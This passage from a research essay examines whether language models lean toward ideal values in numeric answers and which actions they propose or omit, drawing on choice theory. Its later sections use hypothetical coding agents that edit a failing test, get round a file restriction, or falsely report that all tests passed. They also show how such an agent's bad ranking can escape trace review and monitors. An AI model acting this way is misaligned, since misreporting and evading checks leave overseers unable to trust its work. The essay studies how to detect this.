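| Hours of sleep in a night | 7.40 | 7.70 | 3.20 |
| Computer crashes in a week | 0.55 | 0 | 3.80 |

GPT-4 seems to have named a small number almost regardless of the question. For calories a day, it answered 3.7, which is far too few to live on. The ideal was below the average for 30 of the 36 quantities, and exactly zero for 19, so a small number would usually count as leaning toward the ideal. A program that always answered "3" would get 26 out of 36 (a p-value of about 0.006), two more than GPT-4.

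The individual answers fit this habit better than a pull toward the ideal. Where the average was above 3, the sample was below the average for 26 of 28 quantities. The sample was above the average for all eight quantities whose average was below 3, even though the ideal was below the average for six of them. In total, 34 of the 36 samples differed from the average in the direction of 3, and only 24 in the direction of the ideal. When the researchers set the temperature to zero, so that GPT-4 always gave its most likely answer, almost every sample was between 2 and 4.

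The habit also undermines a comparison with people. Sivaprasad and colleagues infer that GPT-4's ideals differ from ours because, across these quantities, the size of its shift had a correlation of −0.02 with the size of the human shift. But if GPT-4 answered "about 3" to nearly everything, the correlation could be close to zero even if it shared our ideals exactly.

The test of 500 quantities may have avoided the problem, because its request for the sample was more natural. But the paper reports only totals for that test, so readers can't check whether the samples were sensible. The most useful check would be to look separately at quantities whose ideal is *above* the average, such as trees planted. A pull toward the ideal would raise those samples, while a habit of naming small numbers would usually lower them. Six of the 36 quantities are of this kind, and the sample rose for only two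 of them, cups of coffee and loads of laundry, which both had averages below 3.

The final version therefore leaves the habit as a possible explanation for familiar quantities, but not for glubbing, where samples rose when high numbers were good. In one variant with values around 445, the samples averaged 489.

Models can favor particular numbers for reasons unrelated to ideals. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) asked models to pick a digit from 0 to 9 at random. A post-trained version of OLMo 3 gave "3" a probability of 69%, whereas its base model gave it 13%. Training text may also contribute. *Benford's Curse* (Shao, Lu and Yang, 2025) found that small digits are more common than large ones in a large collection of training text, and that open models produce them too often in arithmetic. But large numbers can also begin with small digits, as 2,400 does,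 so this bias alone can't explain the 3.7 calories.

### Patients who recover early

Sivaprasad and colleagues also tested whether this lean toward the ideal could matter in practice. They told GPT-4 to act as a doctor and estimate, from a list of four symptoms, how many weeks a patient would take to recover. They then asked it for the average and ideal recovery times. For 26 of the 35 lists, the first estimate fell on the ideal side of the average (p = 0.003), and the ideal was usually shorter than the average. They warn that a hospital relying on such estimates might plan to discharge patients too soon.

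A habit of answering "three" can't explain these results, because the estimates ranged from 2 to 12 weeks. But most of the shifts were half a week or less, and many of the averages ended in .5. For example, for chest pain with shortness of breath, the average was 12.5 weeks, and the ideal and the estimate were both 12. GPT-4 may have given the average as a range, such as 12 to 13 weeks, and the ideal and the estimate as whole numbers. That would produce a half-week shift without any pull toward the ideal. The largest shift was away from the ideal. For a patient with increased thirst, frequent urination, fatigue and blurred vision, GPT-4 estimated 12 weeks, though its average was 9.5 and its ideal was 4.

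The project's summary, *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), advises users to treat a model's samples as "opinions with a moral tilt". The glubbing results support a weaker version of this for some models, when the prompt indicates what is good. The evidence for familiar quantities is too uncertain to support it.

### Training text or post-training

If the lean is at least partly real, it could come from the base model's training text or from post-training.

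Text may over-report good conduct. People probably write more about their runs than about their evenings on the sofa, and health advice often describes what people should do as if it were what they do. A model that learned how often each number appears in such text would give answers that lean toward the ideal without representing anything as good. But the same text would also affect the model's estimate of the average, and the test compares the sample with that estimate. Over-reporting could therefore explain a gap between the two only if it distorted the sample more, which might happen if models learn averages mainly from published statistics and learn what to sample from other text.

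The Llama results give some support to the idea that the lean comes from the pretraining text. Across the five pairs, an average of 62% of samples fell on the ideal side for base models and 69% after post-training, so about two-thirds of the excess over 50% was there before post-training. Sivaprasad and colleagues interpret their results the same way, though they also list the origin of the lean as an open question. The doubts about small numbers and typical people also apply to base models, so part of this excess may not be a lean toward the ideal.

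Post-training could produce a lean by a different route. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, draw on a known result about training with rewards. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the base model's probabilities. If the training fully succeeds, the new probability of an answer x is

new probability of x ∝ base probability of x × exp(reward for x / β)

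where β sets the strength of the penalty. This has the same form as the frequency-times-goodness rule that fitted the flubbing answers. The base model supplies the frequency and the reward supplies the goodness.

In this invented example, a base model outputs 2, 3 or 4 as the number of hours of television a person watches, with the probabilities in the second column. Raters prefer lower figures, so the three answers receive rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0.

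| Answer | Base model | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 20% | 33% | 73% |
| 3 hours | 50% | 49% | 25% |
| 4 hours | 30% | 18% | 2% |
| Mean answer | 3.1 hours | 2.9 hours | 2.3 hours |

With a weak penalty (a small β), the answers move toward the ideal and become less varied. The formula describes the best possible result of one kind of training, which real training only approximates. Rewards for sounding responsible on other subjects might also lower the model's figures for television, even if developers never reward low figures directly, though this is a guess.

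### Predicting what people do

Shapira and colleagues tested whether post-training shifts models from how people behave toward how people should behave. They compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on 10,050 decisions that people had made in multi-round games. The games involved bargaining, persuasion, negotiating a price, or choosing whether to cooperate. The researchers gave each model the game so far and recorded the probability it assigned to each possible next move, such as "accept" or "reject". In each pair, they counted the model whose probabilities correlated more closely with people's actual choices as the better predictor.

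Base models won 213 of 235 comparisons with post-trained models. They still won about five times as often when both received the prompt in the same format. Telling the models to act as a selfish player made little difference. Shapira and colleagues suggest that people in long games bluff and retaliate, and that post-training makes a model less likely to predict such behavior because raters disapprove of it.

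The results reversed when there was no history to respond to. Post-trained models predicted people better in the first round of the bargaining, negotiation and persuasion games. They also won 57 of 71 comparisons on one-round games and 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries. Post-training therefore seems to have changed which behavior the models expect, rather than simply making them worse at prediction. The change seems to help when people behave roughly as theory recommends.

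This is the best evidence here that post-training adds a lean, but the ideal is textbook rationality rather than morality. In the one-round games, predictions were compared with the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player could gain by switching alone. Post-trained models' predictions correlated more strongly with it than base models' did (0.41 versus 0.28 on average). In a prisoner's dilemma played once, the equilibrium is for both players to betray each other, which few people would consider morally ideal.

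The models were also predicting other people's choices. A model could predict that people will retaliate without ever suggesting retaliation, just as the traveller locks her car against thieves without considering stealing anything herself. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) examines something closer to the models' own behavior. It found that simulated social behavior resembles the idealized way people present themselves. It attributes this to post-training but describes its evidence as correlational.

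### Narrower answers are not always better ones

Post-training also makes a model's answers more alike. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced this through the published intermediate versions of the Olmo 3 models. They collected 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

In the version that reasons before answering, the first stage of post-training, which teaches by example, removed 62% of the base model's variety. Its examples came from just two other models. In the version that answers directly, the examples came from more sources, and the first stage removed 38% and preference training another 23%. Both versions ended with little more than a third of the original variety, while models that skipped these stages and trained only on rewards for specific tasks kept 93%. The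 choice of examples therefore seems to matter a great deal. On questions about contested values, the reasoning version lost 78%.

The reasoning version's answers stayed just as uniform when Karouzos and colleagues stopped it from writing out its reasoning, which suggests that writing out the reasoning doesn't cause the narrowing. But they measured only final answers, and a model could consider a wide range of options in its reasoning before settling on the same one each time.

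A model's answers can narrow without leaning toward the ideal. A model that always gave the average for television would have no variety and an α of zero. Models also converge where no ideal is involved. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers in 96 categories. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers for trees, and "hammer" 95% of those for tools. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories where he could compare them. In the open models whose training stages he could examine, teaching by example accounted for the largest part of the convergence.

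Frequency doesn't explain these favourites either. Of all the words the models gave in a category, the top answer was the most common in ordinary text in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but only 4 of 828 answers for vegetables were "potato". So a first answer can differ from the most frequent option without being closer to what is good. Mills and Phillips made a similar point about people, who think of striking zoo animals before quiet ones. Such differences are weak evidence that the ideal influences first answers unless researchers vary the ideal separately, as they did with glubbing.

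Narrowing during post-training may partly explain why the lean appears to grow with model size. According to *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), larger models give less varied answers than smaller ones after post-training, but not before it. Post-training can't be the whole explanation, though, because the share of samples on the ideal side also rose with size among the Llama base models. Rios-Sialer (2026) argues in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* that models first exaggerate whatever dominates their training text, and that post-training then narrows them again toward what developers consider safe and desirable.

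Any narrowing of a model's answers matters for option generation, whatever its direction. A coding agent with a failing test might stop proposing to edit the test because doing so is bad, or because its training removed unusual proposals in general. In the second case, it would also stop proposing harmless but unusual ideas, such as asking the person who wrote the test what it was for.

### From numbers to actions

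In these experiments, the models were mostly making predictions, not decisions. An estimate that a person watches three hours of television is not an option the model is considering. The doctor's estimates are closer to being options, because a hospital might act on them, but they are still predictions.

In another experiment, Sivaprasad and colleagues gave GPT-4 six descriptions of each of eight kinds of thing, including dogs, hospitals and high-school teachers, and had it rate how average, how ideal and how typical each example was. A teacher who captivates her students and gets them into good colleges scored 1 out of 7 for being average, 7 for being ideal and 6.5 for being a "prototypical example" of a teacher. Overall, typicality ratings fell on the ideal side in 39 of 46 cases. A model's judgments of what is normal can therefore include what is good, even for things that have no natural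 scale. But the researchers took the descriptions from Bear and Knobe's earlier study of people, so GPT-4 was evaluating examples rather than generating them.

When models choose among named actions, the actions' value may not affect the choice. Gu and colleagues asked models for a random choice from "left, right, up, down, fire", and the models favoured "up". When the researchers reordered the list, the models favoured "left" and "right" instead.

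The size of a lean among numbers is also a poor guide to how often a bad action would come up. Under the reward formula with β = 0.25, the mean answer about television fell from 3.1 hours to 2.3. Suppose that a base model proposes editing the test in 1% of its attempts, and that training gives this proposal 1 point less reward than any other. The same formula would cut the 1% to about 0.02%, or once in 5,400 attempts. A model could therefore lean only moderately when it gives numbers and still almost never propose the bad action. But if training never scored such proposals, and its effects didn't spread to them from elsewhere, the rate would stay at 1% however strongly the model's answers about television leaned toward the ideal.

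## Which actions language models propose and which they leave out

In an early study from 2023, Poulsen and DeDeo compared the actions a language model listed when asked what an agent could do with what it said the agent should do. Models have changed so much since then that the study is now mainly of historical interest.

In *Human vs. LLM-Generated Possibilities Shape Moral Judgments*, presented at a conference in 2025, Kirfel, Engelmann and Nussberger cite Poulsen and DeDeo for the claim that models generate broader and qualitatively different sets of alternatives than people do. This is compatible with the finding that post-training makes a model's answers more alike, because each list can be broad even if the lists hardly vary. A model might offer the stranded traveller fifteen ways to reach the airport when most people would offer four, and still offer the same fifteen every time.

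The alternatives a model proposes can also affect how people judge someone's behavior. Kirfel and colleagues found that people blamed an agent more after considering actions a language model had generated than after coming up with actions themselves. Suppose the traveller misses her flight, and with it her sister's wedding. Someone who can think only of a taxi and a bus, neither of which came, may blame her less than someone who has just read that she could have asked another driver for a lift. The finding fits the earlier evidence that an agent's action seems more forced when people see few alternatives.

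The conference abstract gives the direction of the effect but not its size. Kirfel and colleagues attribute the effect to the kind of alternatives the model produced. But only one of the two groups had to think of alternatives themselves, and people who have struggled to find options may be more lenient towards someone who faced the same difficulty. Showing a third group a list that other people wrote would help separate the two explanations.

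### A third and fourth way out of a dilemma

In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models choose alternatives they are given and whether they can write good ones themselves. They collected 307 dilemmas, each with two options. About half came from film plots and concerned a person, and the rest put an AI system in a difficult position. To each dilemma they added a compromise, which keeps something important from both options, and a "reframed" alternative, which changes the conflict by bringing in a new principle, a new person or a different timescale.

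Suppose a coding agent finds an error in the shipping calculator on the day a shop's new website is due to open. It could launch the site anyway or delay the launch. A compromise would be to launch with a flat shipping fee until the calculator is fixed. A reframed alternative would be to tell the first customers about the problem and let them decide whether to order now.

People wrote the added alternatives for 164 of the dilemmas, and GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143. Fifteen models and a group of people then chose among the four options, with five people judging each dilemma. The table shows how often they chose one of the two added alternatives.

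| Who chose | When people wrote the alternatives | When GPT-5 wrote them |
|---|---|---|
| People (majority choice) | 60.4% | 62.2% |
| Average of the 15 models | 41.0% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | 45.1% | 90.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.4% | 66.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 23.2% | 74.8% |

The models chose an added alternative over the original options much less often than people did when people had written the alternatives, and much more often when GPT-5 had written them. These differences offset each other, so the totals over all 307 dilemmas were nearly equal, at about 60% for the models and 61% for people.

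Models may prefer options written in a model's style, but the comparison can't establish this because the two sets of alternatives belonged to different dilemmas. GPT-5's dilemmas may have been better suited to a third solution, or its alternatives may have been more specific. If its alternatives were better, people would probably have chosen them more often too, but their rate hardly changed. However, people and models may respond differently to a dilemma's details. GPT-5's preference for its own writing can't fully explain the gap, since all the other models showed one in the same direction.

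Researchers could run a better test with existing materials. GPT-5 also wrote alternatives for the 164 dilemmas that people had worked on, so researchers could offer models both the human and the GPT-5 versions for the same dilemma. If models respond to the style of an option, then anyone who supplies a missing option to find out whether a model would have taken it will get a result that depends partly on who wrote the option.

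How often models choose the added alternatives also depends on the instructions. Choi and colleagues asked the models to consider whether each option was ethical, feasible and helpful in resolving the conflict. A compromise is almost certain to do well on the last criterion. When the researchers tried a neutral prompt on 12 of the models, all 12 chose the added alternatives less often. Claude Opus 4.5's rate fell from 66% to 53%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell by only about one percentage point.

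### What models write when asked for alternatives

In the study, 13 models also wrote a compromise and a reframed alternative for each of the 164 dilemmas. This is more relevant to option generation than choosing an alternative that someone else wrote, which is evaluation. Choi and colleagues had raters compare three of these models' alternatives with ones that people had written. GPT-5's compromises won 58% of their comparisons and people's won 29%. For reframed alternatives, the figures were 68% and 24%.

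The models' advantage was smaller when raters judged whether an alternative was feasible. GPT-5's reframed alternatives did about as well as people's (44% and 43%), and Qwen 3.5 122B's did worse (34%). The task was also hard for the human writers, who were graduate students or graduates with adequate English and had about two hours to write two alternatives for each of at least 15 dilemmas. The raters were native English speakers, who may have rewarded fluent writing as well as good ideas.

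These models can generate respectable moral alternatives when someone asks for them. The study reveals little about whether they would do so unasked, and even less about whether they would propose bad options, because the prompts told them that every alternative must be "realistic, actionable, and ethically defensible". Under that instruction, a model that would otherwise have proposed forging a document would answer much like one that would never have considered it.

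Even among defensible proposals, models and people emphasized different values. Choi and colleagues labelled the values that each reframed alternative expressed. In the dilemmas about AI systems, protection and truthfulness made up 39% of the labels for GPT-5's proposals and 26% for people's. Freedom, learning and adaptability made up 13% for GPT-5 and 26% for people. The models differed a great deal from one another, so GPT-5's apparent caution may not be typical of models. Freedom made up 15% of the labels for a Claude 4.5 model, more than for people, but only 3% for Llama 3.3.

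### Whether the right answer ever came up

A model's final proposal doesn't show which other options it considered. In *AbductionBench*, Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues (2026) searched reasoning traces for one candidate, the correct answer. The tasks require *abductive reasoning*, which means finding the explanation that best accounts for the evidence, as a doctor does when diagnosing an illness. The candidates are explanations rather than actions, but a reasoner still has to generate some before comparing them.

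The researchers had one language model divide each trace into steps and another mark the steps in which the correct answer was raised, weighed, or argued for or against. Across three models, these made up 36% of the steps when the model answered correctly and 16% when it answered incorrectly.

In principle, such marks can distinguish an answer that never appears in the trace from one that the model considers there and rejects. In one task, a mystery about a stolen book, the culprit was Uncle Ezra, but GPT-5.6-Luna accused another character, Rusty. In its trace, the model considered Ezra and rejected him, reasoning that his decoy scheme explained an earlier theft but not the disappearance of the real book. If the trace had never mentioned Ezra, the written reasoning would have suggested that the model reached the same wrong verdict without considering him.

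We can't tell from the 16% average which kind of failure is more common. For 100 failed traces of ten steps each, the average would be 16% if 60 traces never mentioned the correct answer and the other 40 considered it in four steps each. It would also be 16% if every trace considered the correct answer in one or two steps and then rejected it. To find out which is more common, researchers would have to count the traces that never mention the correct answer. Salimi and colleagues report that their examples include both kinds of failure.

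Many of the tasks, like the mystery, also listed the possible answers. The question names Ezra, so a model that ignores him hasn't failed to generate a candidate in the usual sense. The count would be most informative for tasks where the model has to produce the explanation itself.

Language models were better at choosing an explanation than at producing one. On ART, a collection of short everyday stories, they picked the better of two explanations 84.5% of the time but produced a correct one of their own only 38.2% of the time. On e-CARE, a set of questions about causes, the figures were 82.8% and 47.5%. Guessing accounts for part of the difference. If the models guessed at random whenever they didn't recognize the right explanation, they recognized it about 69% of the time on ART and 66% on e-CARE. Strict marking may account for more, since a judging model accepted only explanations that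 matched a reference answer, and a story can have several good explanations. The remaining gap is what one would expect if models often fail to generate an answer they would have chosen from a list.

A candidate missing at the start may also stay missing. In one task, models had to name the group behind a series of cyberattacks as they received new evidence over four to six turns. In 78.5% of 400 runs, the model named the same group on every turn. It went from a wrong first answer to a correct final one in only seven runs. But the models had to give a single name each time, and the researchers had switched off or minimized their reasoning, so other groups may have come to mind without appearing in the answers.

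Failed traces tended to contain more varied explanations than successful ones, perhaps because models try more ideas when a problem is hard. A language model marked both the traces and the models' own explanations. Salimi and colleagues spot-checked its marking but did not evaluate it systematically.

### How often an agent compares two actions

Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured something similar for actions in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* Their agent was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small and fairly old model. It typed commands in a text-based game to do household chores, such as heating an apple and putting it in the garbage can. In one setup the game listed every action it would currently accept, and in the other the agent had to come up with its own actions.

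The researchers wanted to know whether an agent acts better after training to predict the results of its actions. They rewarded one version for accurate predictions, another for predictions that matched the result of an unrelated action, and a third by coin toss. A language model then read 300 reasoning steps from each version in each setup and marked those in which the agent compared mutually exclusive actions.

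| Version of the agent | Steps comparing actions, with a list | Steps comparing actions, without a list |
|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 7.7% | 1.0% |
| Rewarded for accurate predictions | 12.3% | 2.0% |
| Rewarded for matching an unrelated result | 9.7% | 3.7% |
| Rewarded by coin toss | 12.7% | 8.3% |

The researchers trained two more versions by a different method, and both fell within the same ranges. Some of the differences are too small to mean much, since 1.0% and 2.0% of 300 steps are only three and six steps. The rise to 8.3%, or 25 steps, is clearer. It came from random rewards, so the agent can't have learned to compare actions from a reward signal that comparing was useful.

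In every version, at least 87% of the steps contained no comparison at all. If a coding agent hardly ever mentions any alternative to what it does, a trace that doesn't mention editing the test is very little evidence about the agent's attitude to editing tests. A reader would first need to know how often the same agent mentions harmless alternatives, such as rewriting the function from scratch. That rate has to be measured for the agent in question, because more capable models that reason at length may compare actions much more often than this one did.

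Before the extra training, the agent compared actions almost eight times as often with the list as without it. It completed 11.5% of its attempts with the list and 0.02% without it. Much of this gap was probably due to a lack of knowledge about the game, because without the list the agent failed to carry out any action in 98% of its steps. Some of those failures came from commands that the game couldn't interpret, so the agent may sometimes have had the right idea but not worded it in a way the game accepted.

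An agent may reject an option in writing and then choose it anyway. In one trace, the agent was standing at an open microwave with the apple in its hand. It wrote that the microwave wouldn't work and considered the stove, but then tried the microwave "just in case", which heated the apple. So a trace in which a coding agent argues against editing the test is good evidence that the option came up, but weaker evidence of what the agent will do next.

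### When the harmless option is the one missing

An agent can also do harm because a *good* option didn't come to mind. Suppose the coding agent finds that the rounding error is in a file it has no permission to change. It could look for a way around the restriction, or it could stop and tell the user. If only ways around the restriction come to mind, it will choose the best of those. To an observer, the agent will seem to prefer breaking a rule to stopping, even though it never considered stopping.

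Imagine two agents that each stop in 9% of such cases. Stopping occurs to the first agent only 10% of the time, but when it does, the agent stops nine times out of ten. The second agent always thinks of stopping and decides against it 91% of the time. A reminder that it may stop and report the problem would raise the first agent's rate to about 90%, if the reminder affected only which options came to mind. It would leave the second agent's rate at 9%. The first agent needs a prompt and the second needs different priorities, so a developer who can't tell them apart may fix the wrong thing. (In practice, the reminder would also tell both agents that the user doesn't mind if they stop.)

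Che and colleagues recorded how often a web-browsing agent ended its own attempts at a task. The agent attempted each of 201 tasks 64 times. It ended 42% of the attempts with a stop command. The program cut off another 43% because the agent repeated the same action too often, and in 11% the agent ran out of turns. After training with random rewards, the agent ended 53% of the attempts itself, and the program cut off 37% for repetition.

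These figures show that an agent can have a simple way to stop and still often carry on until something else stops it. An agent that keeps clicking the same button has apparently not chosen to stop, but the figures don't show whether it considered stopping, because the researchers didn't check its traces for that option. An agent may also issue a stop command because it believes it has finished, rather than out of caution.

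Asking for information is another harmless option, and an agent may think of asking without thinking of a useful question. In AbductionBench's interactive tasks, which included interviewing simulated patients and investigating faults in computer systems, the models had to gather their own evidence. Only 35% of the runs began with a question or other action relevant to the correct answer. Those runs reached the correct answer 39.7% of the time, compared with 16.6% for the rest. The models' later questions and actions were relevant less often than their early ones. Salimi and colleagues point out that a good first question may not have caused the success, because a model that understands a case better will both ask better questions and give better answers.

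### The experiment that is still needed

None of these studies tests whether models silently filter out immoral actions. A test would have to give a model an open-ended problem, list no actions, and measure how an action's wrongness affects its chance of coming up. Researchers could copy the design of human experiments, such as those in which Kirfel, Mandelkern and Phillips confirmed earlier findings that people see the first actions that come to mind as the most probable and the most moral. But that would not be enough, because if the probable actions are also the moral ones, a model could leave out the immoral ones just because they are rare.

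To separate the two, a researcher could give the agent two versions of the failing-test problem. One includes a note that the shop checked the expected price of 12.50 last week, and the other includes a note that the shop last checked it before its rates changed. Both notes draw attention to the expected price, and editing the test is the same action in each version. But the edit hides an error in the first version and may be the right repair in the second.

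If the agent seldom mentions the edit in either version, it may be relying on something like a cached value, a stored general judgment that editing tests is bad practice. If it mentions the edit only in the second version, it is responding to the present circumstances before it writes anything about the option. That result would be harder to explain by rarity, although the second note also gives the agent a reason to think of the edit.

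Researchers would then need to run the base and post-trained models on both versions and collect thousands of traces from many such coding problems, since rare options are easy to miss. They would also need to track a harmless action that is just as unusual, such as asking whoever wrote the test what it was for. If post-training reduced mentions of both actions equally, it would have narrowed the agent's proposals in general. If mentions of the edit fell much further, and mainly in the version where the edit hides an error, value would be the more likely cause. The researchers would still have to examine the model's activations to find out whether it had stopped generating the option or only stopped writing about it.

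## What a missing option hides about a model's goals

Suppose the coding agent has fixed what it can in the shipping calculator, but one of the 200 tests still fails, and it must report the results to the shop. In its trace, the agent compares a full account of the failure, a one-line note, and a request for another day to work. It sends the full account because the shop can act on it. The option of reporting that all 200 tests passed does not appear in its trace.

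A reader would probably conclude that the agent wants to keep the shop informed. The argument for this has three premises:

1. The agent compared several options in its trace.
2. It picked the one that best keeps the shop informed.
3. An agent picks the option that best serves its goal.

But other goals would lead to the same choice. An agent that only wants the shop to accept its work might also prefer the full account, because a one-line note invites questions and a delay annoys the customer. The two goals conflict over the false report, which would get the work accepted at once, but that option is missing from the trace.

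So the argument needs a fourth premise, that value did not affect which options the agent compared. If the false report is missing by chance, a reader can go through more traces until it turns up and see what the agent does with it. If it is missing because it is bad, it will tend to be missing from exactly the comparisons that would distinguish a good goal from a bad one. The experiments on people give some reason to doubt the fourth premise. For models, the doubt comes mainly from how post-training works, since no study has yet measured silent filtering directly.

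### Two agents with the same record

Imagine two agents that write such reports. Agent A would rather send a false report than an honest one, but it generates the false option in only 1% of its tasks. Agent B generates that option every time and ranks it last, below sending nothing. Over 1,000 tasks, A sends about 990 honest reports and B sends 1,000.

Their traces can look just as similar. Suppose A writes down every option it generates, while B usually dismisses the false report internally and writes about it in only one task in a hundred. The false report then appears in 1% of each agent's traces. Someone who reads 20 traces from each agent will probably find no mention of it. If B wrote down its rejections more often, a monitor that flags every mention of a false report would flag B more than A, although B never sends one.

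The agents behave differently if the shop's manager asks, "Can we say that all the tests passed?" The question adds the false report to both agents' consideration sets. If that is its only effect, A sends the report and B still refuses. The agents may also behave differently if they search for longer, because A may then think of the false report. The table assumes that each round of search gives A an independent 1% chance of thinking of it.

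| Before choosing | Agent A sends a false report | Agent B sends a false report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 round of search | 1% | 0% |
| 10 rounds | 10% | 0% |
| 100 rounds | 63% | 0% |
| 300 rounds | 95% | 0% |
| Someone suggests it | Nearly always | 0% |

A becomes less honest the longer it thinks, though its ranking of options never changes. Its honesty could fall more slowly in practice, because real rounds of search would not be independent. A model that has just written down three honest options may well continue with more honest ones.

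Agent A is an invented case, but training might produce an agent like it, with good habits and a bad ranking. Training can correct how an agent ranks the false report only when the agent considers it. At an inclusion probability of 1%, that happens about 100 times in 10,000 training tasks. If training first cuts the probability to 0.01%, it happens about once. Training that makes the agent less likely to consider the false report therefore leaves fewer chances to correct its ranking. This is an inference, and nobody has shown that it happens.

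### What choices reveal when attention is limited

Economists have long inferred preferences from choices, on the theory that someone who chooses *y* when *x* is available prefers *y* to *x*. *Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) objects that she may not have noticed *x*. A person who looks only at the first page of search results picks the best item there, even if she would prefer one on the second page. If an observer knows nothing about what she notices, any preference is compatible with any choices, because she might have noticed only what she chose each time.

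Masatlioglu and colleagues therefore assume that if someone hasn't noticed an option, removing it doesn't change what she does notice. They call a pattern of attention with this property an *attention filter*. It allows an observer to infer a preference in one situation, when removing an option that the person did *not* choose changes her choice. She must have noticed the removed option, and since she chose something else while it was there, she preferred her original choice to it.

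A researcher could try this on the reports by using a form that fills in the test results automatically, which makes a false report impossible. If the agent then switches from the full account to the one-line note, it had noticed the false report and preferred the full account to it. If the agent doesn't switch, the researcher learns nothing about whether its ranking is good or bad. In most tasks A, whose ranking is bad, would carry on as before because it hadn't thought of the false report, and B, whose ranking is good, would carry on because it never wanted to send one.

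Repeated choices can reveal more than single ones. In *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, Manzini and Mariotti (2014) give each option a fixed chance of entering the consideration set, and show that choice frequencies then determine both the preferences and these chances. Their rule for how often an agent chooses option *x* from a menu *M* is

p(x, M) = γ(x) × ∏ (1 − γ(y)), with the product taken over every y in M that the agent prefers to x

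Here γ(x) is the inclusion probability of *x*, and each factor 1 − γ(y) is the chance that the agent overlooks a particular option *y* that it prefers to *x*. These chances are multiplied because the rule treats them as independent. The agent therefore chooses *x* when it thinks of *x* and of nothing it prefers to *x*. If it thinks of nothing, it gets a default, such as leaving a shop empty-handed or, here, sending no report.

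Now take an agent that sends an honest report in 95% of its tasks, a false one in 1% and none in 4%. The rule allows two quite different explanations:

| | If it prefers false reports | If it prefers honest reports |
|---|---|---|
| Considers the false report | 1% | 20% |
| Considers the honest report | 96% | 95% |
| Sends honest / false / none | 95% / 1% / 4% | 95% / 1% / 4% |
| Sends a false report when an honest one is impossible | 1% | 20% |
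| Sends an honest report when a false one is impossible | 96% | 95% |

In the right-hand column, the agent lies only when the honest report hasn't occurred to it. This differs from Agent B, which would rather send nothing than lie. Data from the original task can't distinguish the two explanations, however much the researcher collects, but removing an option can. Removing the option the agent likes less never changes how often it chooses the one it prefers, while removing the preferred option makes it choose the other more often. If the researcher uses a form with no space for reporting failures, a few dozen runs should be enough to tell a lying rate of 1% from one of 20%. Removing the lie instead would require thousands of runs, because the rates of honest reporting to compare would be 96% and 95%.

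Their 2012 working paper of the same title also gives a way to calculate an inclusion probability without knowing the agent's preferences. It requires three options, and the frequency *d* with which the agent takes the default when only two of them are available:

γ(x) = 1 − √( d(x, y) × d(x, z) / d(y, z) )

Suppose the agent in the left-hand column can also ask for another day, and considers doing so half the time. It will send nothing in 3.96% of tasks when it can only lie or be honest, in 49.5% when it can only lie or ask for a day, and in 2% when it can only be honest or ask for a day. The researcher can calculate the false report's inclusion probability from these three rates, without reading any traces. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives 0.0396 × 0.495 ÷ 0.02 = 0.9801. The square root, 0.99, is the probability that the agent doesn't consider the false report,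 so the inclusion probability is 1%.

The rule also explains why more thinking made Agent A worse. Manzini and Mariotti show that if two agents have the same ranking, the one that overlooks less makes better choices by that ranking, and by A's ranking the better choices are false reports.

All of this depends on the inclusion probabilities staying the same when the menu changes. Cattaneo, Cheung and colleagues (2024) criticize this assumption because it rules out people giving each option more attention when there are fewer. But Manzini and Mariotti prove that if the probabilities can vary freely between menus, the preferences are "entirely unidentified". Language models seem likely to violate the assumption, since a different menu usually means a different prompt. The default matters too, because when an agent must keep searching until it finds something to choose, the frequencies of two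 options can fit either ranking.

### Assuming that the agent saw every option

Someone who takes an honest report as evidence that the agent rejected a false one is assuming that the agent considered both. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) study this mistake in robots that learn what people want by watching them. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts with flashy packaging because she doesn't notice a cheaper pack that contains more. A robot that thinks she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

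The robot in their model assumes that people usually, but not always, choose what they value most. It uses the formula that Phillips and colleagues used for which options come to mind, but with an option's reward in place of its cached value. Here, β measures how reliably a person picks the best option. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to work out which rewards would make the person's choice likely.

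The same calculation shows how much a reader can overestimate the evidence from honest reports by assuming that the agent also considered false ones. Suppose β is 3 and the reader thinks the agent is equally likely to have an honest goal, which gives an honest report 1 point and a false one 0, or a dishonest goal, which reverses the points. If the agent always considers both reports, it sends the honest one 95% of the time with an honest goal and 5% of the time with a dishonest goal. One honest report therefore raises the probability of an honest goal from 50% to 95%, and a second raises it to 99.8%. But if the false report comes to mind in only 1% of tasks, the agent will report honestly at least 99% of the time with either goal, so a hundred honest reports should raise the probability of an honest goal only to 71%.

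Freedman and colleagues tested such errors in small simulated worlds, where the robot had to learn how much a person minded lava and delay. They measured how much reward the robot lost by acting on what it inferred from the wrong set of options instead of the right one. The median loss was zero. But in one case the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal square, and so missed a path that avoided the lava. The robot treated that path as one the person had considered and rejected, and performed worse as a result.

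The average loss was by far the largest, at 2.059, when the person had overlooked her best option and was also considering options the robot didn't know about. When the robot knew about all the options she was considering, the average loss was 0.228. The losses differ because when the robot is wrong about her alternatives, her choice can look like the worst one available, and the robot then infers the opposite of what she wants.

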